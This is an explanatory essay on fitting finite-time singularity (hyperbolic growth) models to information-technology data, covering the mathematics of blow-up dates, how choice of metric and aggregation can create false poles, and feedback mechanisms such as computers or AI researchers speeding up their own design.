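# Fitting singularity models to the growth of information technology: can a critical date be found?

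## What a finite-time singularity is, and why it was sought in technology

An equation has a finite-time singularity if the quantity it describes grows to infinity at a finite date. Information technology has long seemed a natural place to look for one because engineers use computers to design new computers, so one improvement in computing can bring the next one sooner. The question is whether anyone can calculate the date of the singularity if technology speeds up as it grows.

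People had tried this with other quantities first. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to world population and got a critical date of Friday, 13 November 2026. Two years earlier, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to them to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Nobody knows exactly what von Neumann meant by the word. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)*, suggest as one possibility that he meant it mathematically, as a curve approaching a vertical line. They complain that later writers on the future of technology hardly ever took that reading seriously.

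### Four ways to grow

The easiest way to tell growth curves apart is to watch the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. A library that starts with 1,000 books and buys 1,000 a year doubles its stock in one year, takes two more years to double it again, and four more for the next doubling. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays constant. Moore's law is the familiar example. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a given area of chip would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years.

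Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time falls by a fixed percentage each year and never reaches zero. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time falls by a fixed number of days each year, so it reaches zero on a date that can be calculated from the fitted curve.

| Type of growth | Rule | What the doubling time does | Infinite at a finite date? |
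|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dA/dt = c | Lengthens; each doubling takes twice as long as the one before | No |
| Exponential | dA/dt = c A | Stays constant | No |
| Double exponential | dA/dt = c A log A | Falls by a fixed percentage per year, never to zero | No |
| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = c A^(1+ε), with ε above zero | Falls along a straight line to zero | Yes |

Here A is the quantity being measured (bits stored per dollar, say), dA/dt is its rate of increase, and c is a constant that sets the pace.

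### The equation and its solution

The last rule in the table covers more than hyperbolic growth if ε can take any value:

dA/dt = c A^(1+ε)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportional increase per year, as c A^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the growth exponent. At ε = 0 the growth rate is c and the curve is exponential. Doubling A doubles the growth rate at ε = 1 but raises it by only about 7% at ε = 0.1. When ε is negative, the growth rate falls as A increases, and at ε = −1 A grows linearly.

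Solving the equation for ε above zero takes three steps. Put everything that involves A on one side:

A^(−1−ε) dA = c dt

Add up both sides from today, when A has the value A₀, to some later time t:

(A₀^(−ε) − A^(−ε)) / ε = c t

Then rearrange:

A^(−ε) = A₀^(−ε) − ε c t

The right-hand side is a straight line that starts above zero and slopes down. The left-hand side is 1 divided by A^ε, so when the line hits zero, A has become infinite. That happens at the blow-up date, tc:

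tc = 1 / (ε c A₀^ε)

Since c A₀^ε is today's growth rate, the time left until tc equals 1 / (ε × current growth rate). The solution is A = [ε c (tc − t)]^(−1/ε), a negative power of the time left. Mathematicians call the point where such a curve becomes infinite a pole.

The current growth rate and the growth exponent ε are therefore enough to calculate a singularity date. A technology that grows at a continuously compounded 40% a year with ε = 0.1 has 1/(0.1 × 0.4) = 25 years left. Halving ε to 0.05 doubles that to 50 years. The growth rate is easy to estimate from a data series, but ε describes how that rate changes as A grows, which is much harder to estimate from noisy data.

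The formula for the time left holds at every moment on the curve. Turned around, it gives the growth rate as 1/(ε × time left), and because the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate:

doubling time = ε ln 2 × (tc − t)

This is a straight line with slope −ε ln 2 that reaches zero at tc. In the 40% example, the doubling time starts at about 21 months and shrinks by about 25 days a year. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) drew this line for six measures of storage, bandwidth and computing, and estimated the singularity for each as the year when its extended line reached zero.

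In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) distinguish two meanings of "doubling time". The first is ln 2 divided by the current growth rate, which is how long a doubling would take if the rate stayed constant. The second is how long the next doubling actually takes. On a hyperbolic curve the rate rises during the doubling, so the actual time is shorter, equal to (1 − 2^(−ε)) times the time left before the pole. Their example has ε = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If the 4.5 months come from the current growth rate, the pole is 16.65 months away and the first actual doubling takes 3.94 months. If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, the pole is 19.00 months away. They chose these values as an illustration and make no forecast from them. The two definitions nearly agree for small ε, but here the choice between them moves the pole by more than two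 months, so it matters when comparing published dates.

### Infinitely many doublings in four years

With ε = 1, each doubling takes half of the remaining time. If four years remain, the first doubling takes 2 years, the next 1 year, then 6 months, then 3 months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit inside four years. Most of the growth comes near the end. After three and a half years A is only eight times its starting value, and the tenth doubling, which takes it past a thousand times that value, finishes about a day and a half before the pole.

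This series also underlies the oldest argument for expecting a pole in computing. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces the argument to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because each doubling takes researchers two years of work. Then suppose that machines take over the work, and that they think as well as the researchers and run on the chips they design. Once the chips are twice as fast, the machines think twice as fast, so the work for the next doubling takes one year instead of two.

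In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from the intelligence explosion that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which each machine designs a more intelligent successor. Either could happen without the other. If both happened, with each generation twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within the four years. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would stop the process somewhere. The series also assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of thinking as the last and nothing else that takes time.

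If the nth doubling instead takes 2/n years (2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months, and so on), the doublings still get shorter without end, but their total duration has no limit. At the four-year mark, A has doubled only three times. After ten years it has doubled 82 times, growing by a factor of roughly 5 followed by 24 zeros, and is still finite. In the long run, this growth is a double exponential. Someone who saw only the first two doublings could not tell this series from the one that ends in a pole.

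Ord gives a general test for whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. If the speed of growth is a positive function f(A) of the current level A, the time needed for a small increase is the size of the increase divided by f(A). The total time to reach infinity from a starting level A₀ is therefore the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ upwards, and there is a singularity only if that integral is finite. Growth at the rate A log A narrowly fails this test, while A (log A)² passes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, which is a fair rule of thumb but a little too narrow. Both f(A) = A (log A)² and f(A) = e^A reach infinity at a finite date, although the first eventually outruns every hyperbola and the second lags behind every hyperbola as that date approaches.

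### Three meanings of "singularity"

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from the word "singularity". Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in use. This section needs to distinguish three of them.

The mathematical singularity is the pole. It is a property of the equation, whether the equation describes bandwidth, rabbit populations or stock prices.

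The technological singularity is the claim that at some point in history technical change escapes human prediction or control. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge spread the term with an essay in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide public in 2005. Vinge tied it to the arrival of machines more intelligent than humans, after which he thought people could not foresee what would happen. Kurzweil put more weight on accelerating change in general. Neither forecast a pole, a finite date at which a modelled quantity becomes infinite. Sandberg notes that Vinge's essay has no quantitative model, and Kurzweil derived equations with a pole in an appendix to his book but rejected them.

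Hyperbolic growth and machines surpassing human intelligence can each occur without the other. The price of storage could follow a hyperbola for a century without any machine becoming intelligent. Conversely, Sandberg describes a model in which machine ability rises linearly from far below the human level and eventually passes it. Even without acceleration, the consequences could be as large as any Vinge had in mind.

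The third meaning, a critical point, comes from physics, where it is a condition at which matter changes from one kind of organisation to another. For example, a magnet heated to its critical temperature loses its magnetism. As it nears that temperature, its response to an outside field grows as a negative power of the remaining temperature difference. This is the same form as the hyperbolic solution above, with temperature in place of time. In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette borrowed the term for poles they fitted to population and economic data, and they interpreted such a pole as a sign of a coming abrupt change of regime. The phrase "technological critical point" comes from their usage.

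### What people make of the pole

Hardly anyone in this literature expects a physical quantity to become infinite. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among his nine meanings of "singularity" but says that few if any people find it plausible, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes it. Researchers disagree about what a curve with a pole is useful for.

Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales interpret the pole as a sign that a regime change, a lasting change in the rule by which the quantity grows, must come before the blow-up date. Kurzweil, in a 2003 exchange that Ord cites, accepted that growth was faster than exponential but preferred the double exponential because he could not see how infinite knowledge could arise in a finite world. Others, including Theodore Modis in Sandberg's survey, interpret the steep stretch as the early part of an S-curve, which climbs quickly and then levels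 off below a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) applies the same interpretation to recent AI systems. Nagy and colleagues concluded that no one could yet tell from the information-technology data whether the curve had a pole or was superexponential without one.

In the logistic, the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls from the start, so the doubling time never shrinks. A record with shrinking doubling times therefore cannot be the start of a single logistic. It could combine several logistics, as one technology takes over from another, and the 2026 paper uses a product of several S-curves that flattens only after the last has passed its midpoint. It could also be a damped hyperbola. Ord gives a version in which the damping term is negligible early on but grows until it halts the rise.

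Some economists reject the equation because it reaches infinity. Sandberg describes two growth theorists who accept only curves on which knowledge is never infinite at a finite future date and never zero at a finite past date. Values of ε above zero break the first condition and values below zero break the second, so only the exact exponential survives. Sandberg seems right to reply that nobody expects a rough model of a complicated process to hold for all time. The exponential would fail that standard too, since populations and economies run into limits long before infinity. A hyperbola can still describe a few decades of growth well, even if it stops fitting afterwards.

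A finite stretch of data cannot show whether there is a pole. Ord's test covers all values of A up to infinity, including those nobody has observed, and faster growth at higher values can make up for slow growth at lower ones. He gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This growth is superexponential, but if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stays finite at every date. To get a blow-up date from those three growth rates, one has to assume the power law first.

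## Choosing what to measure: storage, computing, communication and copying

So far A has stood for any growing quantity. To calculate a date, we have to choose a specific one. In information technology, the candidates include the best performance of a single machine, the best performance per dollar, the total capacity of the world's machines, and the amount of data people store, send or copy. These can grow at very different rates over the same years. Some ways of counting even produce a pole when nothing in the technology is speeding up.

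### Performance per unit and per dollar

In 2006 Heebyung Koh and the MIT engineer Christopher Magee compiled the six data series that Nagy and colleagues later searched for singularities. They classified information technology by what it does to information, regardless of the machine used. Storage keeps information over time, communication moves it between places, and computing transforms it. Each function has one metric for performance and one for performance per dollar.

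| Function | Performance | Performance per dollar | Technologies, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Bits per unit of volume | Bits per dollar | Punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Communication | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second, per kilometre, per dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cable |
| Computing | Millions of instructions per second | The same, per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then computers built from vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

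A series should track a function such as storage rather than one technology, because every technology eventually reaches a limit. A series for magnetic tape alone would level off, even though storage as a whole kept improving on disks. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, gives the example of a logistic curve fitted to Moore's original chip data. The curve has a ceiling below 10,000, but the real figure was about a billion by 2008. He also points out that computing had improved by seven orders of magnitude before Moore made his prediction, and a series that starts with the first chip omits that improvement.

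Joining different machines into one series does not seem to have created artificial jumps. In 2008 Koh and Magee, in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, extended the method to energy technology and reported no discontinuities in either information or energy technology, even where one technology displaced another. They estimated progress at 19–37% a year for information and 3–13% for energy, and described both as exponential. Nagy and colleagues found superexponential growth in the same information-technology data, so a well-chosen metric does not settle the shape of the curve.

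Both groups used a record series, which keeps a data point only if it beats everything before it. This suits an incomplete archive because it requires data on only the best disks, not every disk ever sold. But if the archive is less complete for the early decades than for the later ones, the early records will be too low and growth will look faster than it was.

Performance alone leaves out price, and the fastest computer of a given year may be one that hardly anyone can afford. Dividing performance by price fixes this, but the result then depends on the value of the dollar. Koh and Magee's figures are in inflation-adjusted 2004 dollars. Without this adjustment, falling inflation can make steady growth look like acceleration. If computing per real dollar improves at a steady 40% a year while inflation falls from 8% to 2%, growth per unadjusted dollar rises from about 30% to about 37% a year.

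Neither kind of metric measures how many people use the technology, so a disk that exists only in a laboratory can set a record without having any effect outside it. Magee deliberately leaves out adoption, while conceding its economic importance.

### Installed capacity and actual use

Adding up all the machines in the world takes use into account again, but it requires many more decisions about what to count. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, describe the choices behind their inventory for 1986–2007, which covered 60 categories of technology from books to hard disks. They measured storage by what the devices could hold, full or empty, and communication by what people effectively transmitted. They did not try to separate original information from duplicates, so a thousand copies of a film count a thousand times.

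Estimates of computing capacity depend heavily on which devices are counted. General-purpose computers, from pocket calculators to supercomputers, made up 41% of total computing capacity in 1986 but only 3% in 2007, when most of the rest was in graphics processors. Hilbert and López admit that their list of special-purpose devices is incomplete.

The definition of a "bit" also matters. In the second part of the article, Hilbert and López distinguish the binary digits a device can hold from the information left after software has removed all repetition. They illustrate this with one megabyte of hardware filled with video. Assuming typical compression software for each year, it held the equivalent of 0.0167 fully compressed megabytes in 1986, 0.33 in 1993, 0.45 in 2000 and 1 in 2007, a 60-fold increase with no change in the hardware.

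That growth was also uneven. Compression added a factor of only 1.35 between 1993 and 2000, then 2.2 between 2000 and 2007. If hardware had grown at a constant rate throughout, video storage would have grown exponentially when measured in binary digits, but faster than exponentially when measured in compressed bits. Both counts are legitimate, but the first measures disk capacity and the second measures how much video people can keep on those disks.

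Other researchers have counted words or minutes of use. Minutes of use cannot have a pole, because nobody can watch more than 24 hours of video a day.

### Copying

Copying fits none of these metrics well, partly because the word covers several things. To copy a file, a computer writes the same bits somewhere else. To run a second copy of a program at full speed, you need a second computer or spare capacity on the first. To copy the computer itself, you need a factory. For each, one could measure the cost of one more copy, the time until that copy can be copied in turn, and the number of errors. But files, running programs and computers need separate series, because cheap file copying does not make chip factories any faster.

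AI workers (AI systems that do research or other jobs) combine all three. A trained model's file is easy to copy, but the number of copies that can work at once depends on the available computers. Ord therefore measures AI labour as computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it. If both double, the workforce quadruples. He stresses that this measures quantity, not intelligence, so a pole in it would be a "labour explosion" of equally clever workers.

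*Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) treats digital information as the latest in a line of replicators that runs from RNA through DNA to human language. A video "reproduces" when somebody downloads it, at almost no cost, and popular files become more abundant, as successful genes do.

One of their weaker comparisons is the claim that digital copying is orders of magnitude more faithful than the best DNA copying. They put the error rate of DNA copying between one in 10^8 and one in 10^10, and that of digital copying between one in 10^6 and one in 10^17, so the claim is true only towards the better end of the digital range. They support it with the 15 to 17 significant digits of an ordinary laptop. That seems to be a mix-up, because those digits are the precision of the laptop's arithmetic, not how often it miscopies a file.

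The example cited for copying speed is a bacterium that doubles in about ten minutes and has a genome of 5 million base pairs. At two bits per base pair, it copies about 17 kilobits per second, which is slower than a dial-up modem. But each copy also copies itself, so one cell becomes 64 after an hour and 4,096 after two. This growth is still only exponential as long as each round takes ten minutes.

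The best-known figure in the article is a forecast by Gillings and colleagues that digital storage, growing at 30–38% a year, will match the information in all the DNA on Earth in about 110 years. Digital storage held about 5 × 10^21 bytes in 2014, and the DNA amounts to an estimated 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, or 1.3 × 10^37 bytes at four base pairs to the byte. Storage would therefore have to grow by a factor of 2.65 × 10^15, a little over 51 doublings, which takes 110 years only at 38% a year. It would take 135 years at 30%, and 128 at the doubling time of 2.5 years given on the same page. Elsewhere they write "within a century", which would require growth of about 43% a year. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) found growth of 23% a year for all stored information, including analogue, and at that rate it would take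 about 170 years.

The comparison also depends on which copies of the genome are counted. Gillings and colleagues count one genome per person, about 1.5 gigabytes, and find that digital storage in 2014 held about 500 times as much information as the genomes of everyone alive. Hilbert and López count the DNA in every cell of the body and get roughly 10^22 bytes for a single adult, about twice what all the world's digital storage held in 2014.

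Measuring flows of information instead of stocks also changes the result. A Big Think article reports an estimate that internet traffic, at 10^14 bits per second, is less than a billionth of the biosphere's information flow and will overtake it in 2113.

Neither forecast contains a blow-up date. Gillings and colleagues describe a "critical point" at which biological and digital information might compete or merge, but they calculate when an ordinary exponential crosses a fixed level. Any growing exponential eventually crosses any higher level, and nothing special happens to the curve when it does.

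### Units that create or remove a pole

Ability is even harder to measure than storage. Ord notes that people do not agree on what intelligence is, and that agreement would not be enough. Even if we could rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, we would still need to decide what numbers to give them before we could calculate a growth rate.

His example is the Elo rating in chess, which is a logarithmic scale. A lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning. If a program gains 50 points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow by 33% a year. Progress in the same games can therefore look linear or exponential, depending on the measure. If an index is the logarithm of a logarithm, linear growth in the index means double exponential growth in the underlying quantity.

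Whether growth is superexponential therefore depends on the scale, but whether there is a pole depends on it less. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too, and similar measures always share a blow-up date. A is similar to both log A and log log A, although the pole is practically invisible in log log A. If A = 1/(time left in years), then a month before the pole, A is 12 and log log A (using natural logarithms) is 0.9. One second before the pole, A has passed 31 million and log log A is still below 3.

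This robustness is of limited help in practice, because A and log A share a true blow-up date but cannot both be hyperbolas. Suppose that A is a hyperbola with ε = 1, that ten years remain, and that log A is currently 5. Plotting the doubling time of A and extending the line to zero gives the correct ten years. The same method applied to log A, using the current value and slope of its doubling time, gives 12.5 years.

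A bounded score removes the pole. If a machine makes 0.10 errors per hour and engineers cut this by 0.01 every month, the error rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero after ten months. The average time between errors starts at 10 hours, reaches 20 after five months, 50 after eight and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. This curve is a perfect hyperbola, but the infinite value means only that the machine has stopped making mistakes. Physicists call such a pole a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the choice of measure and disappears under a different one. Ord warns that the "time horizon" used to track AI progress is somewhat like this.

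Measuring copying in copies per dollar has the same problem. If the price of a copy fell linearly, copies per dollar would become infinite when the price reached zero.

A quantity may be too narrow to represent progress in general, even if its growth curve has a pole under any sensible rescaling. Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would make current AI systems good at everything, since much of their recent progress came from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. "Effective compute" could go to infinity while performance on other tasks levelled off.

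### Totals that speed up when their parts do not

Adding together quantities that grow at different rates can also produce a false pole. Suppose that 99% of the world's computing capacity grows at a continuous 20% a year and the remaining 1% at 60%. The growth rate of the total rises even though each part's rate stays constant, because the faster-growing part makes up more and more of the total.

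When growth is hyperbolic, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls in a straight line to zero, as does the doubling time. For the total, this reciprocal starts at 4.9 years. After about 11.5 years, the two parts are equal, the total grows at 40% a year, and the reciprocal is 2.5 years. A straight line through these two points reaches zero a little after year 23.

| Year | Share of the fast part | True growth rate of the total | Growth rate on the fitted line |
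|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| 11.5 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 15 | 80% | 52% | 57% |
| 20 | 97% | 59% | 139% |
| 23 | 99% | 60% | Over 1,000% |

The true growth rate never passes 60%. Three and a half years after the second point, the false hyperbola is still only five percentage points off, an error that noisy data could easily hide. A careful analyst with data for every year would notice that the reciprocal does not fall in a straight line between year 0 and year 11.5, but there would be little sign of this in only a few data points.

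Real totals combine components that grow at different rates. In Hilbert and López's inventory, broadcasting grew at about 7% a year and telecommunication at 28%, but telecommunication was still under 3% of all transmitted bits in 2007. At those rates, telecommunication would have taken nearly twenty more years to match broadcasting, and the total's growth rate would have risen over that time from under 8% a year to 17.5%. In computing, general-purpose machines grew at 61% a year and special-purpose ones at 86%. Had both rates been constant, the total's growth rate would have risen from about 76% a year to 85%.

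Hilbert and López treat storage capacity as the product of the number of devices, the hardware capacity of each, and the compression of the content. If these factors grow at continuous rates of 10%, 30% and 15% a year, storage capacity grows at a constant 55% a year. A product of exponentials is always exponential, however fast it grows. Adding is less safe because the growth rate of a sum of exponentials rises over time if their rates differ.

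### Picking the series after seeing the curve

With this many quantities, units and totals to choose from, someone looking for a pole can find one. If 20 independent series are all truly exponential, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test for acceleration by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If only that series is published, a chance result will look like evidence of acceleration.

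The choice of measure can also create a pole. For any growing quantity that will reach a target, 1 divided by the remaining gap goes to infinity on the day the quantity gets there. If digital storage kept growing at 38% a year, applying this measure to the gap between storage and the DNA of the biosphere would turn Gillings and colleagues' crossover into a singularity around 2124.

Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning about cutting a series into segments after looking at it: "one can tell any choice of stories". The warning applies equally to choosing the series. The best protection is to fix the quantity, the unit and the starting date before looking at the shape of the curve. By this standard, Koh and Magee's metrics are unusually good evidence, because they were chosen to estimate constant growth rates, not to look for a pole. The six series are not all independent,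 though. A disk that packs more bits into the same volume is often cheaper per bit as well, so the curves for the two storage metrics will tend to bend together.

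## What mechanism would have to be at work for a blow-up date to exist

A hyperbola's good fit to the record does not justify extending the curve to its pole, even if the metric was fixed in advance. Nagy and colleagues fitted four kinds of curve to each of their six series. The curves lay close together over the years with data but diverged widely a few decades later. To prefer one extension over the others, we need a reason why the growth rate should keep rising as the technology improves, including at levels nobody has seen yet.

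A pole can also lie ahead when the growth rate has not been rising. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumes that human engineers of constant ability improve AI exponentially until it is as capable as they are. AI then takes over the engineering, and its growth follows dA/dt = kA². In his example, processor performance doubles every 18 months and the human brain is 100 times as fast as a modern supercomputer. AI takes over after ten years, and the pole comes 2.2 years later. Matching the brain's processing speed is a poor test of whether a machine can do an engineer's job. But if he is right that the growth law changes, a curve fitted to the first ten years would give ε = 0 and no sign of a pole.

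### The blow-up condition

By the test from the first section, growth at the rate dA/dt = f(A) has a blow-up date only if the integral of 1/f(A) from today's level A₀ to infinity is finite. A^(1+ε) passes for any ε above zero, and A log A narrowly fails. For f(A) = c A log A, the time needed to reach a level A₁ is

(log log A₁ − log log A₀) / c

Since log log A₁ has no upper limit, no finite time is enough.

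Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^ε under the power law, but only adds a fixed amount to it under A log A. Doubling times under A log A therefore shorten about as slowly as those in the earlier series of 2/n years.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved several cases near this boundary. The table shows some of them, with A starting at 1 and growing at an initial rate of 1 per unit of time.

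| f(A) | A at time t | Pole |
|---|---|---|
| A | e^t | None |
| A (1 + log A) | exp(e^t − 1) | None |
| A (1 + log A)² | exp(t / (1 − t)) | t = 1 |
| A^1.01 | (100 / (100 − t))^100 | t = 100 |
| A² | 1 / (1 − t) | t = 1 |

An exponent closer to 1 delays the pole, but any exponent above 1 still produces one. Growth under a rule with a pole can also be much slower than growth under a rule without one. At t = 5, A reaches 169 under A^1.01 and about 10^64 under A (1 + log A). The first rule gives the higher growth rate only when A passes about 10^281, which no quantity in information technology will come near, so its pole has no practical importance.

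### Why Kurzweil preferred A log A

Kurzweil chose A log A partly to avoid infinite knowledge, but in the 2003 exchange that Sandberg quotes, he also tried to justify the formula directly. He thought that the internet's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, so the total value of a network with n users grows as n log n. Under Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that the total value grows as n², the same reasoning would give a pole at a finite date.

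Ord arrived at a similar argument independently. If each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, A, perhaps because they learn a little from each other, progress follows A log A. He thinks this is possible but fragile, since duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of this narrow range. Kurzweil's version has the further problem that a network's value to its users is not the rate at which it produces new knowledge.

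Kurzweil also had a more detailed model, in which the growth of knowledge depends on computing speed multiplied by the resources that society devotes to computing. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and the resources grow exponentially, independently of knowledge. The relative growth rate of knowledge then rises exponentially, so knowledge grows as a double exponential. Sandberg asks why the resources should not grow with knowledge too. If they were proportional to it, knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to its square and become infinite at a finite date. Any exponent above 1 has this effect, so it would be enough for resources to grow as knowledge to the power 0.1, which makes the total exponent 1.1. I think this objection is decisive against the model, because under Kurzweil's own "law of accelerating returns" people devote more resources to a process as it becomes more effective.

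### Computers that speed up their own designers

The argument from ever shorter doublings in the first section simplifies a model in which somebody has to buy the computers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, tracked C, the size of the computer science community with machines counted as members, and x, the computing power one dollar buys. Both start at 1:

dC/dt = R x

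d(log x)/dt = a C

Here R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The constant a is (ln 2)/4, so that the humans alone would double x every four years. Eliminating x gives

dC/dt = a (C² − 1)/2 + R

The C² term produces a pole for any R above zero. Solomonoff put the pole at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Exact integration gives times about a tenth of a year shorter. Cutting the budget R by a factor of 100 makes the time to the pole less than five times as long, because even a small budget buys more machines every year as prices fall.

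Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. If the price halved every four years, 10,000 such machines would cost about 100 million dollars in 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year would make R 0.1, which puts the pole 11 years later, around 2036. He did not expect anything to become infinite, but he thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

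The weak point is the second equation, in which every doubling of x takes the same amount of research. Solomonoff knew that the result depended on this. Computing had become steadily cheaper only because engineers kept finding new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He wrote that for technologies not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tested how far he could weaken such assumptions. His model relates world knowledge W to computing power V by dW/dt = 1 + V, where the 1 is the steady contribution of humans. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W, and got a pole. He then judged this too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. Setting V = W removes the pole and gives exponential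 growth, but V = W² gives a pole again, at t = π/2.

Moravec gets the square by assuming that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Neither effect alone would produce a pole. His later equations show that any exponent above 1 is enough.

The same holds if we count generations of machines. Ord credits Moravec with noticing that the designers' speed does not have to grow exponentially for the total design time to be finite. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design, and the machines that design the nth generation are n² times as fast as those that designed the first. The design times are then 2, 1/2, 2/9, ... years, which add up to about 3.3 years. If the machines are only n times as fast, the total is infinite.

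### Research labour that can be copied

Economists have an equation that allows for ideas getting harder to find, and recent models of automated AI research start from it. In the notation of Li and colleagues, it is

dA/dt = c E^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the quality of the software and E is effective research labour. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of c E^λ A^(−β), so more labour raises it and a higher A lowers it.

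With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as A rises. The economist Charles Jones, who introduced the equation in 1995, attributed technology's steady exponential growth to population growth. For the growth rate to stay constant, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so technology grows λ/β times as fast as the research workforce. If λ equals β and the workforce grows by 2% a year, technology does too. Population growth limits the growth of technology because better technology does not produce trained researchers at a matching rate.

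AI researchers remove this limit. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research, so E = kA. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c k^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = c k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power law with ε = λ − β. In terms of the returns ratio r = λ/β, ε = β(r − 1), so there is a pole if r is above 1. Published estimates of r leave room for both outcomes. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β.)

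Suppose that λ = 0.8 and that A and the workforce both rise tenfold. The extra labour speeds up research by a factor of 6.3. If β = 0.5, ideas become 3.2 times harder to find, so the growth rate doubles and the model has a blow-up date. If β = 1, ideas become ten times harder to find and the growth rate falls by 37%.

Economists had already found a loop of this kind in human history. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, which Sandberg describes, better technology feeds more people, and more people have more ideas, so population grows at a rate proportional to its own square. That loop depended on births, and world population stopped following the hyperbola around 1970. Intelligent machines could be copied without births or schooling. Solomonoff pointed out that training the first one would be expensive but the next would cost very little, because the contents of the first machine's memory can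 be transferred to it. Growth would then be limited by hardware instead of population.

The step E = kA also assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to choose the problems or check the results, they can limit the pace of research however many copies of the AI are running. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's count of 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday in its research organisation in mid-August 2026. They warn that this measures running time, not effective labour, and that the company's computing power was also growing.

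The loop also needs a large enough share of the new labour. Li and colleagues show that moving a constant share of the AI workforce to other tasks, such as safety work, only delays the pole, but moving a growing share can remove it. With their illustrative r of 1.386, growth becomes merely exponential if 47% of the workforce has been moved by the time A has risen tenfold, and 85% by the time it has risen a thousandfold.

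### Real loops take time

In all these equations, a better machine immediately helps to design the next one. In practice, people or machines have to design, build and deploy the better machine before it can help. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time and argues that it largely determines whether there is a pole.

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity at t = 1 in the continuous equation. If each round instead takes one unit of time and adds A² at the end, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is double exponential growth, but A is finite after any number of rounds, because a finite number of finite additions has a finite sum.

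A pole therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the durations of the rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the amounts they add. Ord's theorem states that there is a pole if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... has a finite total, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... grows without limit.

Each condition is necessary, however strongly the other holds. If the durations have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the additions have a finite total, A never passes a fixed level. If both conditions hold, A passes every finite level by the date when the durations reach their total.

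Suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This case passes, because the durations add up to about 100.6 years while the additions have no limit, so there is a pole. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. This case still fails, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite total, so A never becomes infinite. Anyone watching the two would probably guess wrong about which has the pole, since after a million rounds and 13.5 years the first has gained only 14.4 and its graph is close to a straight line.

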